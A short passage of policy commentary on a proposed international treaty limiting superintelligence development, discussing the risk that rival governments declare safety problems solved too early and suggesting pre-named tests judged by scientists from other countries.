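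Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may come to fear a rival's secret project more than the end of the treaty, and decide to build superintelligence themselves. Both governments would then have a reason to make the opposite mistake and declare the safety problems solved too early, and the consensus rule would not stop them. The treaty could instead name the tests in advance and have scientists from several other countries judge the results. The two powers would probably find this easier to accept at the start, before either knew which result it would want.
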